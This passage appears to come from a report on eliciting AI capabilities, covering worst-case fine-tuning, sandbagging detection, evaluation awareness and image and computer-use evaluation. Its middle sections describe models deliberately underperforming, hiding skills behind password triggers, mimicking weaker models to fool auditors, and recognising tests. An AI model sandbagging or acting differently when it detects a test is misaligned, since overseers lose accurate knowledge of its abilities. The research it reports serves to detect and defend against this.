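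An evaluator can set that number from the intended user's budget without settling the rest of the dispute. Both the base model and the trained model need testing, because plain reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable but lose some of its rare successes. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems the base model solved but the trained model did not, along with the final score. The base model may be more capable for a user who can check answers and try hundreds of times, but the trained model will usually be more capable for a user who needs the first answer to be right, or for an agent whose task would be ruined by a mistake at step 30.

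### Worst-case fine-tuning

Anyone can fine-tune a model once its weights are public, and the developer can't take them back. Before releasing them, the developer should therefore try to train the model to be as dangerous as a capable attacker could make it.

OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025). It then compared the fine-tuned model with its closed model o3 and with other developers' open-weight models. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level of risk in both fields. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biology capabilities available from open-weight models but did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to its decision to release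 the weights.

The comparison with o3 concerns how dangerous gpt-oss could become, and its reliability depends on how well OpenAI had judged o3 and how much effort it put into training gpt-oss. The comparison with other open models concerns how much the release adds to what attackers already have, so a release can pass it even if every available model, including the new one, is dangerous. Both conclusions cover only the methods available in 2025.

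Not all other developers have published comparable work. Five models in the Future of Life Institute's comparison had no reported elicitation methods. One of them, GLM-4.6, came out with open weights later in 2025.

### How fine-tuning goes wrong

If test questions or close copies get into the training data, the model can memorize the answers. The leak may be indirect, because a stronger model that writes the demonstrations may have seen the test. The usual sign is a much higher score on the test set than on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. Evaluators should search the training data for near-copies before fine-tuning, and write some new tasks to use afterwards. They can also train a second copy of the model on the same questions with the answers shuffled. If that copy improves nearly as much, the gain probably came from learning the answer format and not the subject matter.

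Training on a narrow set of tasks can also damage older skills, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. An agent trained on short answers may stop using its tools or reasoning at length, and then fail tasks it used to solve. Evaluators can detect the damage by running unrelated benchmarks before and after training and listing the tasks that only the original model solved. To limit it, they can mix ordinary tasks into the training data, train for less time or use a smaller adapter. If the aim is to estimate a ceiling, they should count the lost tasks as solved, since anyone with the weights could use either version.

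Too little effort is harder to notice, because the result is just a low score. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared full fine-tuning on 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations, with five trials of each. Scores varied widely between trials when there were few demonstrations, and less when there were more. On one 24-billion-parameter model, the researchers' own method, which makes more targeted changes, did better with 4 demonstrations than full fine-tuning did with 16. An evaluator who had run full fine-tuning once on a handful of examples could easily have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

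Demonstration quality also matters. In experiments, password-locked models fine-tuned on weak demonstrations performed below their known ceiling. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* argues that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. The equivalent mistake in reinforcement learning is to train on tasks so hard that every attempt fails. Training then has nothing to reinforce, so the score stays flat even if a few demonstrations could have helped the model start succeeding.

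Evaluators should suspect that they have put too little effort into fine-tuning if repeated runs give very different scores, if the score is still rising as they add data, or if the model can't fit its training examples. They can also try the same procedure on a skill of similar difficulty that the model has already shown in another set-up. If training fails to bring out that skill too, the model's failure on the dangerous task is little evidence that it lacks the ability. If training does bring out that skill, but the model still fails the dangerous task after several runs with more data and different training settings, evaluators can report how much training they did and that it wasn't enough.

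## Models that hold back on purpose

The methods described so far assume that the model is trying to do the task. *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, whether chosen by the model or by whoever trained it. If a model understands a dangerous chemical reaction but describes it plausibly but incorrectly during a safety test, the evaluator may conclude that the model doesn't understand it.

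Sandbagging is harder to notice than a refusal because the model doesn't openly decline. In a transcript, it can look exactly like a failure caused by poor elicitation. A better tool or a clearer prompt usually fixes poor elicitation, but a sandbagging model can keep underperforming even with the better tool.

A developer might train a model to sandbag so that it passes a safety test, or a model might sandbag in pursuit of some aim of its own. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, add that sandbagging could also arise by accident. Developers who try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model sometimes only hide it. And if training a model not to refuse discourages only open refusals, the model may learn to give poor answers instead. So when evaluators use a helpful-only model, a transcript without refusals doesn't guarantee that the model did its best.

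### Evidence from current models

Models can underperform when asked to, and can imitate the scores of a weaker system. There is less evidence that they do so unprompted. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* cites a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which models deliberately underperformed in controlled settings without being told to. The researchers had built those scenarios to see whether models would scheme, so we can't infer from the results how often, if ever, models deliberately underperform in normal capability tests.

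METR's automated monitors for cheating also look for deliberate underperformance, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In 2025 Taylor and colleagues thought that the models of the time would probably not get past basic monitoring. But Redwood Research has since published the view that models could plausibly hold back undetected in tests of whether they can secretly undermine their overseers. If so, finding no deliberate underperformance is only modest reassurance that there was none.

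### Hiding an ability in order to find it

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model suspected of sandbagging, and its score rises from 30% to 50%. The evaluator still can't tell whether 50% is the best the model can do. Researchers avoid this problem by using models in which they have hidden an ability themselves, so they already know the full score.

A *password-locked model* performs well only when the prompt contains a secret string. To build one, researchers fine-tune a strong model to give good answers when the prompt contains the password and to imitate a much weaker model's answers when it doesn't. They can then use the password to confirm that the ability is still there, and test whether an elicitation method can recover it without the password. As Donoway and colleagues did for small amounts of training, they measure success as the share of a gap recovered, here the gap between the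 model's scores without and with the password. If a model scores 20% when locked, 80% with the password and 65% after elicitation, the method recovered 45 of 60 points, or 75%.

Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models in 2024, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter coding model learned to write code as badly as a 1-billion-parameter model. On tasks that needed long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a whole program.

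Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also improved performance on others, including abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password. The training seems to have undone a general tendency to hold back, as well as improving the model at particular problems. Reinforcement learning was less reliable, and recovered most of the hidden performance only if the model could start from reasonably good demonstrations. That is a problem for testing a model that is better than any available expert, because nobody can write good demonstrations for it.

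### The Elicitation Game

In 2025 Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared several elicitation methods in *The Elicitation Game*. Some of their locked models, including versions of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, hid hazardous knowledge on multiple-choice tests, and others hid the ability to write code. They also made a tougher lock by adding *circuit breaking*, which disrupts the model's internal states whenever the password is missing.

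Researchers tried prompting, fine-tuning and *activation steering*, which adds a fixed amount to some of the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a prompt. On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning brought out the hidden knowledge, but steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked.

Code was probably harder because a multiple-choice answer needs only one correct letter, while a program needs hundreds of correct tokens in a row. Small error rates therefore compound, as in the earlier example of a 40-step solution. With fine-tuning, the order of difficulty can be reversed, as Greenblatt's results showed.

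### Setting activations to their honest values

Steering may have failed because it pushed activations by the wrong amount. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, set them to a particular value instead. They recorded a model's activations in about 40 pairs of honest and sandbagging runs. At each layer, the difference between the two averages gives a direction $v$, a list of numbers scaled to length 1. They then changed the activations $h$ at a few layers to

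$$h' = h - (h^\top v)\,v + t^* v,$$

where $h^\top v$ is the activations' current position along that direction and $t^*$ is the average position in the honest runs. This leaves everything else about the activations unchanged.

In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the position was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers moved the position from locked to unlocked, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, near +31, and then jumped. Setting the position to zero moves it only 29% of the way, which explains why this simpler method recovered 34% of the hidden performance on average, compared with 98% for grafting.

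The table shows how well grafting worked on different kinds of locks. A share above 100% means the model did slightly better than it did with the password.

| Model and hidden ability | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, school science questions | 94–101% |
| *The Elicitation Game*'s two locked Mistral models, hazardous knowledge | 94% and 99% |
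| *The Elicitation Game*'s locked Gemma-2-9B, hazardous knowledge | 44% |
| Three models trained by reinforcement learning to answer wrongly when the prompt looks like a test | 95–101% |
| Three locked coding models, writing code | 92–105% |
| One locked general-purpose model, writing code | 39% |
| *The Elicitation Game*'s circuit-broken model, counting only coherent text | 35% |

Grafting appeared to recover 89% on the circuit-broken model when Le and colleagues looked only at which answer letter the model favoured, but much of the model's text was incoherent when it wrote freely. This supports the explanation for why code is harder, since a method can be good enough to produce the right letter and still fail over a longer answer. Evaluators who test elicitation methods only on multiple-choice questions may therefore overrate them.

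Fine-tuning recovered 90–103% on the eleven locked models, so grafting roughly matched it without changing any weights or using correct answers. But the honest runs came from using the password, which a real evaluator wouldn't have, and without it the method recovered only about 28%. With the password, two to five pairs of runs were enough, and they could come from a harmless subject. A direction found with school science questions also brought out knowledge of hazardous biology. The direction does have to come from the same kind of sandbagging, since one found by instructing a model to underperform recovered almost nothing from a model with a trained lock. Le and colleagues concede that they haven't tested sandbagging that arises naturally.

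### Silencing attention heads

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* examines attention heads, the model components that carry information from one token to another. The researchers gave four models of 20 to 70 billion parameters 400 general-knowledge questions, instructing each model to answer correctly in one condition and wrongly in the other. They recorded which heads' outputs rose and fell together and sorted the heads into groups.

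In all four models, heads had fewer links within their own group when the model was sandbagging. The drop was small, 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of all possible links, but it appeared with each of four grouping methods. Silencing the heads that had lost the most links raised accuracy in the sandbagging condition more than silencing the same number of random heads did on average. Accuracy in the honest condition fell by at most 1.25 points.

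The method helped most when combined with others. With five worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B scored 20% while sandbagging, and silencing the selected heads raised this to 47%. Training a small adjustment to those heads brought it to 77%, compared with 74% for a low-rank adapter, and the results varied much less between trials. The researchers concede they haven't shown that the changes in the links cause sandbagging.

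These results come from models instructed to fail. On *The Elicitation Game*'s two password-locked Mistral models, silencing attention heads raised scores by at most about 1 point over prompting alone. Five worked examples raised the scores to 58% and 51%. Full fine-tuning reached only 28% and 18%, perhaps because it used too few demonstrations for a multiple-choice lock. Evaluators should therefore try methods that take less compute even when fine-tuning is available.

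Changing activations seems to raise scores much less in models that aren't holding back. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to amplify selected activations in seven ordinary models, which raised scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test, by 1 to 7 points. In the eleven locked models, grafting had nearly closed gaps of 77 to 98 points. A very large gain from such a small change is a reason to suspect a lock, but the two studies used different methods and tests, so their results don't establish how large the gain must be.

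### Auditing games

An evaluator who has recovered an ability may still not know whether the model was hiding it. In an *auditing game*, researchers test whether evaluators can tell by asking one team to find the sandbagging models that another team has made. AISI ran such games with colleagues from FAR.AI and Anthropic. In each game, a red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team of three or four people had to identify them.

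The red team put little effort into fooling the testers in a trial game. In the final game it tried hard, and the blue team had two phases with the same five models:

| | Trial game | Final game, without training | Final game, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 40 person-hours | 160 person-hours | 80 more person-hours |
| Sandbagging models caught | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Honest models wrongly accused | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
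| Models judged correctly | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase of the final game, the testers put the probability that each honest model was sandbagging above 90%. They may have exaggerated, because the rules rewarded extreme answers. The only model they recommended deploying, Cedar, was sandbagging on most of the tests. The red team had trained it to copy the answers of a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, so its mistakes looked like the honest mistakes of a less able system.

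The other sandbagging model, Oak, held back only on capture-the-flag tasks. Its "password" was a two-space indentation in the description of its tools, and with the usual four spaces it underperformed. The testers suspected Oak in the first phase, after a new prompt raised its score by 8 points, but lost confidence in that suspicion in the second phase.

The red team had also given some models odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives, which made honest models look suspicious. Another honest model was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing. The testers expected more from a model of that apparent size, so they mistook its ordinary failures for sandbagging. Prompting was also a poor way to detect sandbagging, because some prompts unrelated to the task, such as Bible verses, raised the scores of honest models about as much as those of sandbagging ones.

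The testers also used *probes*, simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes correctly picked out Cedar across many tests, but they also reacted to the double negatives. The testers had no good way to separate the two effects, so they didn't rely on the probes.

In the second phase, the testers fine-tuned models on one correct answer to a question from the test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which revealed that it had been holding back. The testers ran out of time before they could try this on Oak's capture-the-flag tasks, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Giving Oak its password raised the score by only 13 points, so the training must have done more than remove the password lock. It also raised the scores of models that weren't holding back, in one case by 10 points on difficult science questions.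 Most models reached nearly 100% on noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training for removing sandbagging but not as proof that a model was sandbagging. That is often enough for an evaluator measuring maximum capability, who can use the higher score without knowing why the earlier one was lower. Training on demonstrations from other tasks helped with Cedar but not with Oak, so evaluators may need a correct answer for each dangerous skill they test. Training against refusals did not reveal hidden performance in either model.

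### Built locks and natural ones

Researchers made the locks in all these experiments, and a model that sandbags for its own reasons might behave differently. Taylor and colleagues think password-locked models may be easier to elicit than such models. A lock is a fixed behavior, while a model with its own aim might notice what the evaluator is doing and resist. Redwood Research is also unsure how far results from auditing games apply to real models.

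The built models may equally be harder to catch than a model that plans its own sandbagging. Such a model might write down part of its plan, where a tester could read it. Cedar and Oak did not need to reason about when to fail, because the red team had trained the behavior into them directly. A trained lock is also a realistic example when the concern is a dishonest developer, who could build one the same way.

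Researchers have tried to make the locks more natural. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models without a password. These models learned to fail whenever the prompt suggested a test, however it was worded. Grafting still worked on them, but it failed in three of four usable trials on a version that had to write out text instead of choosing a letter. Greenblatt and colleagues also locked models from the start of their training, instead of adding the lock to a finished model, and got broadly similar results.

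This evidence doesn't settle how sandbagging would work in models that develop it naturally. It is strongest where it shows a method failing. One team spent 240 hours on five models and wrongly accused two of the three honest ones, so it did not have a reliable test for sandbagging. The same methods would work on real cases only if those were much easier to detect. But Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models are too few to estimate error rates, and both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same original model.

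### When a model recognises the test

To sandbag only when it matters, a model must be able to tell what kind of test it is taking. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. On 16 November 2026, METR published a note by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor on how well models distinguish capability tests from alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves, for example when it has a chance to break a rule. The researchers had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Models often detected that an environment looked fake or that a task was a trap.

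The ability to recognise tests doesn't show that models deliberately lower their capability scores, but it makes this harder to rule out. If a model behaves honestly in an alignment test that it has recognised, that is little evidence that it tried its best on a test of biology or hacking. Evaluators therefore can't use a good alignment result to show that a low capability score reflects the model's real ability.

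Making tests more realistic helps up to a point. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) studied whether four models would sabotage safety research during simulated work as research assistants at an AI company, and whether the models could distinguish tests from real use. AISI reports that an improved scaffold removed most of the clues in the surroundings, but that models asked to spot alignment tests could still recognize them from the tasks. The same problem probably affects tests of dangerous capability, since a question about making a virus more harmful will look like a safety test in any setting.

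Further training may make this problem worse. OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning continued, o3 and its newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen, in both capability and alignment tests, even though the training was meant to improve their capabilities.

Awareness of being tested can affect a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about being tested, yet respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Their beliefs about the test's purpose helped explain the difference. Such beliefs could also affect capability scores, since a model may try harder than usual if it takes a task for a coding benchmark and hold back if it takes it for a check on dangerous skills. An evaluator can look for this by presenting the same tasks both ways. If the model scores clearly higher on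 one version, and does so again on new tasks, the higher score is the better estimate of what it can do.

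## Images and computer screens

Even at full effort, a model can fail a visual task because it never receives the detail it needs. Software usually shrinks large images before the model processes them, which can blur small labels. The evaluator still sees the sharp original, so nothing in the transcript looks wrong.

### How an image becomes tokens

The provider's software first scales the image down if it exceeds the model's limits. It then divides the image into square patches, and the model turns each patch into a token that it processes alongside the tokens of the text. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, Claude's patches measure 28 by 28 pixels, so an image $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high costs

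$$\lceil w/28 \rceil \times \lceil h/28 \rceil$$

tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels needs 36 patches in each direction, or 1,296 tokens. OpenAI's recent models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels.

Suppose a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shows a shelf of bottles, with lettering 20 pixels high on the labels. If the software reduces the photograph to a width of 1,600 pixels, the lettering shrinks to 8 pixels, which may be too small to tell similar letters apart. If the evaluator instead cuts out a piece 1,600 pixels wide, the software doesn't need to shrink it and the lettering stays at 20 pixels. Three overlapping pieces cover the full width, but they use more tokens than one reduced image.

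The table applies the two companies' current limits to such a photograph, assuming that it is 3,000 pixels high:

| Model and setting | Limit per image | Width the model receives | Height of the lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 4,784 tokens | About 2,200 pixels | 11 pixels |
| Older Claude models | 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1,568 tokens | 1,269 pixels | 6 pixels |
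| GPT-6 Astra, "original" (the default) | 65,535 pixels on the longer side and 30,000 patches | 4,000 pixels | 20 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 2,500 patches | About 1,800 pixels | 9 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 by 512 pixels | 512 pixels | Under 3 pixels |

Google's *Media resolution* lists token limits per image for Gemini 3 and 4, from 280 on the lowest setting to 2,240 on the highest, with a default of 1,120.

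Evaluators who keep the default image settings can lose detail without noticing. GPT-5.4's default allows at most 2,500 patches and GPT-5.5's allows 10,000, so the same test program may give the newer model four times as much image detail. That difference could account for part of any improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

Rejecting an oversized image with an error message is safer than silently shrinking it. OpenAI rejects a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel image on Astra's "original" setting because it needs too many patches (35,344), but shrinks the same image to 1,600 by 1,600 pixels on "high". Anthropic lets users choose to have oversized images rejected.

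### Locating the failure

To find out whether a model fails at reading the image or at reasoning about it, an evaluator can run each task three ways: with the image, with an accurate description in its place, and with neither. A person should write the description, preferably without seeing the question. In the third case, the prompt should ask for a best guess, because otherwise the model may just reply that the image is missing.

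Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. It scores 40% with the image, 75% with the description and 25% with neither.

The 35-point gap between the description and image scores suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model can reason about the contents but has trouble extracting them from the image. The person who wrote the description may have already interpreted some of the image, for example by describing a drawing of a handle as "the left valve is open". The evaluator can ask a second person to describe only shapes, positions and text, and see whether the score drops. It also helps to run the task with the image and the description together. If that score is well below 75%, the image may be distracting the model.

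The model scored 15 points higher with the image than with neither, which suggests that it gets something useful from the picture, though perhaps only its general subject. With 100 questions, and assuming independent errors, the 95% margin of error on this gap is about 13 points, so the true benefit could be as small as about 2 points.

Guessing would also score 25%, so there is no sign that the text gives the answers away. If the model had scored 38% with neither, its 40% with the image would be almost no evidence that it could read images. MathVerse, a benchmark of 2,612 mathematics problems with diagrams, tests for such shortcuts. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) explains that MathVerse's design separates models that interpret the diagram from those that work out the answer from the question's text. A score at chance doesn't fully rule out leaks, though, since the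 text may give away a few answers while the model does worse than chance on other questions.

The model also missed 25% of the questions when it was given the description. It may have lacked the knowledge or reasoning to answer them, or the description may have left out a detail. The evaluator has to read those transcripts to find out.

If the image seems to be the problem, the next step is to crop the relevant part by hand and show it at full size. If the model then succeeds, it had either received too little detail or looked in the wrong place. If it still fails, it may be misreading the cropped image. OpenAI warns that its models can misinterpret upside-down text, struggle to distinguish solid lines from dashed ones, and give only approximate counts of objects.

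### Raising the resolution

The simplest fix is to send more pixels. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends starting with the "original" setting for dense scans, screenshots, handwriting and tiny labels. More pixels are most likely to help a lot when the answer depends on a small part of a large picture, as in the benchmark HR-Bench. For ordinary documents, Google finds that quality usually stops improving at 560 tokens a page.

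Claude's limit on the longer side of an image rose from 1,568 pixels in Opus 4.6 to 2,576 in Opus 4.7. The technology site allthings.how reports that the score on a visual-acuity benchmark from the security company XBOW rose from 54.5% to 98.5% between the same two models. The models differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gain to resolution. An evaluator could isolate the effect of resolution by giving Opus 4.7 the same images shrunk to the old limit.

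### Cropping and zooming during reasoning

Early multimodal models typically took in an image once and did the rest of their reasoning in text. *Thinking with images* lets a model crop and enlarge parts of the image as it reasons. The model receives each crop as a new image, so it can use a full image's worth of tokens on one small region. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) credits OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, with making the approach popular.

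Image tools raised the scores of two Anthropic models substantially, according to *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), an outside summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6, no tools | Opus 4.6, tools | Mythos Preview, no tools | Mythos Preview, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigQA (figures from biology papers) | 58.5% | 75.1% | 79.7% | 89.0% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a screen) | 57.7% | 83.1% | 79.5% | 92.8% |
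| CharXiv Reasoning (scientific charts) | 61.5% | 78.9% | 86.1% | 93.2% |

Human experts scored 77.0% on FigQA. Opus 4.6 nearly matched them with tools but scored far below them without tools, so an evaluator who tested it only without tools would have underestimated it. Mythos Preview gained fewer points from the tools, but they removed a slightly larger share of its errors (46–65%, against 40–60% for Opus 4.6), so they are still worth trying on stronger models. According to *Section 6* (2026) from the same summary, the tools included cropping and a Python sandbox with image-processing software, and the scores don't separate their effects.

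A higher score with a cropping tool doesn't prove that the crops helped. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested this on six open models by secretly replacing every crop a model requested with one from a random part of the same image. The table shows their results on V*, a benchmark that requires finding small details in large photographs:

| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops |
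|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |

DeepEyes and Thyme did about as well with useless crops as with real ones. Thyme did 2 points better with random crops than with no tool, so most of its small gain on this benchmark came from something other than the crops.

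Mini-o3 and the two Qwen models clearly responded to the crops they received, but the collapse in their accuracy with wrong crops exaggerates how much they needed the tool, since all three scored above 80% without it. They often identified a crop as wrong and requested another until they ran out of calls. Mini-o3 reached the call limit in 85% of its runs. When forced to answer at the limit, the models recovered some of the lost accuracy but still scored well below their results with real crops.

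Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of single crops. Let $g$ be the probability the model gives to the correct option minus the probability it gives to the strongest wrong one. The *visual evidence gain* of a crop is

$$g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{random}},$$

the difference between $g$ after the real crop and $g$ after a random one, with everything before them unchanged. If $g$ is 0.7 after the real crop and 0.3 after the random one, the gain is 0.4.

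On V*, 81% of DeepEyes's crops changed $g$ by less than 0.01, compared with 56% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. But Qwen3-VL-8B made 64% of its crops when $g$ was already above 0.95, so many of them could only confirm an answer it had effectively reached. Its other crops had an average gain of 0.55. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, however, its crops had an average gain of −0.20, meaning they pushed the model away from the correct option more than random crops did.

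Across five benchmarks, the effect of having the tool ranged from a gain of 21.3 points for Mini-o3 on one benchmark to a loss of 3.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B on another. Evaluators estimating a model's ceiling should therefore run it both with and without the tool.

A crop can also lose its meaning without its surroundings. For example, a close-up of a switch may not show which machine it controls. *ResVision* (2026) describes showing the model each crop next to the complete image, a remedy that is easy to copy in any scaffold.

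### Numbered marks, measurements and transcripts

Drawing numbered marks on an image helps a model that recognises the right object but gives its position badly. A separate program outlines and numbers the objects, the model answers with a number such as "7", and the program looks up that object's position. Researchers popularised this method in 2023, when models were poor at giving coordinates. It is less necessary now that models locate objects better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro without tools. Marks can also cover small details, and if the program outlines only the items that matter, it does part of the task for the model.

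Code is more useful when the task depends on an exact measurement. Suppose a chart's axis runs from 0 to 100 over 480 pixels and one bar is 312 pixels high. A model estimating by eye might answer 60 or 70, but a short program can count the pixels and calculate $312/480 \times 100 = 65$. Code can also turn an upside-down scan the right way up or increase its contrast. In *S1-VL* (2026), code also draws auxiliary lines, as a student might on a geometry problem. *IQA-T1* (2026) distinguishes such edits from a newer approach in which the model generates a new image as a step in its reasoning. Generating an image can help the model picture an arrangement, but the new image may contain things that were not in the original.

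Code-based image tools have a mixed record in open models. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Thyme, which uses Python for its image operations, scored 2.6 to 6.3 points higher with tools than without. But replacing its crops with random ones changed its scores by only about a point in either direction, so the gain didn't depend much on which parts of the image it cropped.

With separate transcription, the model first writes out all the text and numbers in the image, then answers from what it wrote. The evaluator can check the transcript to see whether an error came from reading or reasoning. In the three-way example, a transcript as good as the human description might raise the score from 40% towards 75%. Transcripts work well for forms and tables but lose much of the information in a map or diagram. An early misreading also carries through to the answer, so the model should keep access to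 the image. If a different model writes the transcript, the score measures the two models together.

### Fine-tuning for image tools

Fine-tuning can teach a model when and how to call a zoom tool. *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small Alibaba model, on four visual benchmarks. The model averaged 52.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 64.3% after reinforcement learning with GRPO, so evaluators who stopped at the first stage would have missed 12 points. The largest gain from reinforcement learning was on InfoVQA, a set of questions about infographics, where the score rose from 34.9% to 59.5%.

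The model may have learned to reason better, to answer in the right format or to use the crops. Testing the trained model with random crops, as Wang and colleagues did, would help show which. *Learning to Think with Images* cites several studies that found most of the gain from this kind of training comes from the model's own improved ability, not from the images the tools return. *S1-VL* finds that existing training datasets often include needless operations and uninformative crops, so a model may learn to call the tool without learning to use what it gets back.

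### What an agent receives from the screen

In computer use, each step of the agent loop gives the model a screenshot, and the model responds by clicking or typing. Some scaffolds add an *accessibility tree*, a structured list of on-screen buttons, text fields and labels that the computer keeps for screen readers. The original OSWorld benchmark allowed both screenshots and accessibility trees, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026).

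Structured text gives exact names and positions, so the model doesn't have to read small print or guess where a button is. But it can leave out content drawn as a picture, such as a chart, map or video frame, and a long page can fill the context window. To estimate a ceiling, evaluators should normally provide both screenshots and structured text. Running the agent with only one of them is a version of the three-way test. If adding structured text to the screenshots raises the score sharply, reading the screen was probably part of the problem.

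ScreenSpot-Pro measures click accuracy separately, with 1,581 tasks in which a model must find an item in a screenshot of professional software. If a task takes 20 clicks and a single miss ruins it, a model that hits each target 92.7% of the time, as Astra did on this benchmark, will finish about 22% of the time. At 76.9%, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, it would finish 0.5% of the time. Real agents do much better because most targets are easier and an agent that notices a miss can click again.

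A scaffold can also turn accurate clicks into misses. Anthropic explains that Claude gives positions on the resized image. If a scaffold shrinks a screen from 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to 2,576 by 1,449, a correct click at (1,000, 600) belongs at about (1,491, 894) on the real screen. If the scaffold doesn't convert the position, it will click almost 600 pixels away. This spurious failure looks like poor vision in the transcript.

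### Long tasks and step limits

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, introduced 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent submits a travel expense claim. It has to follow a tutorial, find the evidence in emails and bank records, notice a new message that arrives during the work, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The agents receive only screenshots and may take up to 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the original OSWorld benchmark, but those tasks typically take a person about two minutes.

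The researchers found that agents lost track of constraints, missed new information and skipped checks, but rarely failed at basic clicking or coding. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own mistakes. A better view of the screen would therefore fix only some of the failures. The models also differed in how much they relied on the screen. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and direct requests to programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about evenly between these methods and the visible interface. An evaluator who wants to measure screen use specifically has to restrict the other methods.

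A step limit can change which model appears stronger, because some models do more in each step. With *batching*, a model issues several actions before it sees the next screenshot. In its best run, Opus 4.8 made 482 tool calls per task in 103 steps. Batching raised the share of tasks completed from 18.5% to 20.6% for Opus 4.8 and from 13.9% to 18.2% for Opus 4.7.

Without batching, Opus 4.7 completes far fewer tasks when the step limit is lower. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* reports that under a lower limit, it completed 4.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.5, which always batches, completed 13%. At 500 steps, GPT-5.5 still completed 13.0%, but Opus 4.7 without batching completed slightly more. An evaluator who used only the lower limit would have concluded that GPT-5.5 was almost three times as capable. The higher limit is expensive, though. The best Opus 4.8 run cost about $72 per task, or $7,800 for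 all 108.

### Two scores from one benchmark

OSWorld 2.0 checks an average of 27 points in each task. *Full completion* is the percentage of tasks in which the agent gets every point, and the *partial score* gives credit for incomplete work. If $s_i$ is the share of credit earned on task $i$, from 0 to 1, and there are $N$ tasks, *RSIAgent* (2026) defines them as

$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{Full} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}.$$

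The second sum counts only tasks with full credit. An agent that passed 24 of 27 equally weighted checks on every task would have a partial score of 89% and a full completion rate of zero.

Two published figures show how misleading a mixture of these measures can be:

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Headline score | 20.6% | 72.6% |
| Measure | Full completion | Partial score |
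| Tasks | All 108 | 82 that work without internet access |
| Version of the benchmark | 24 June | 8 August |
| Tester | The benchmark's makers | OpenAI |

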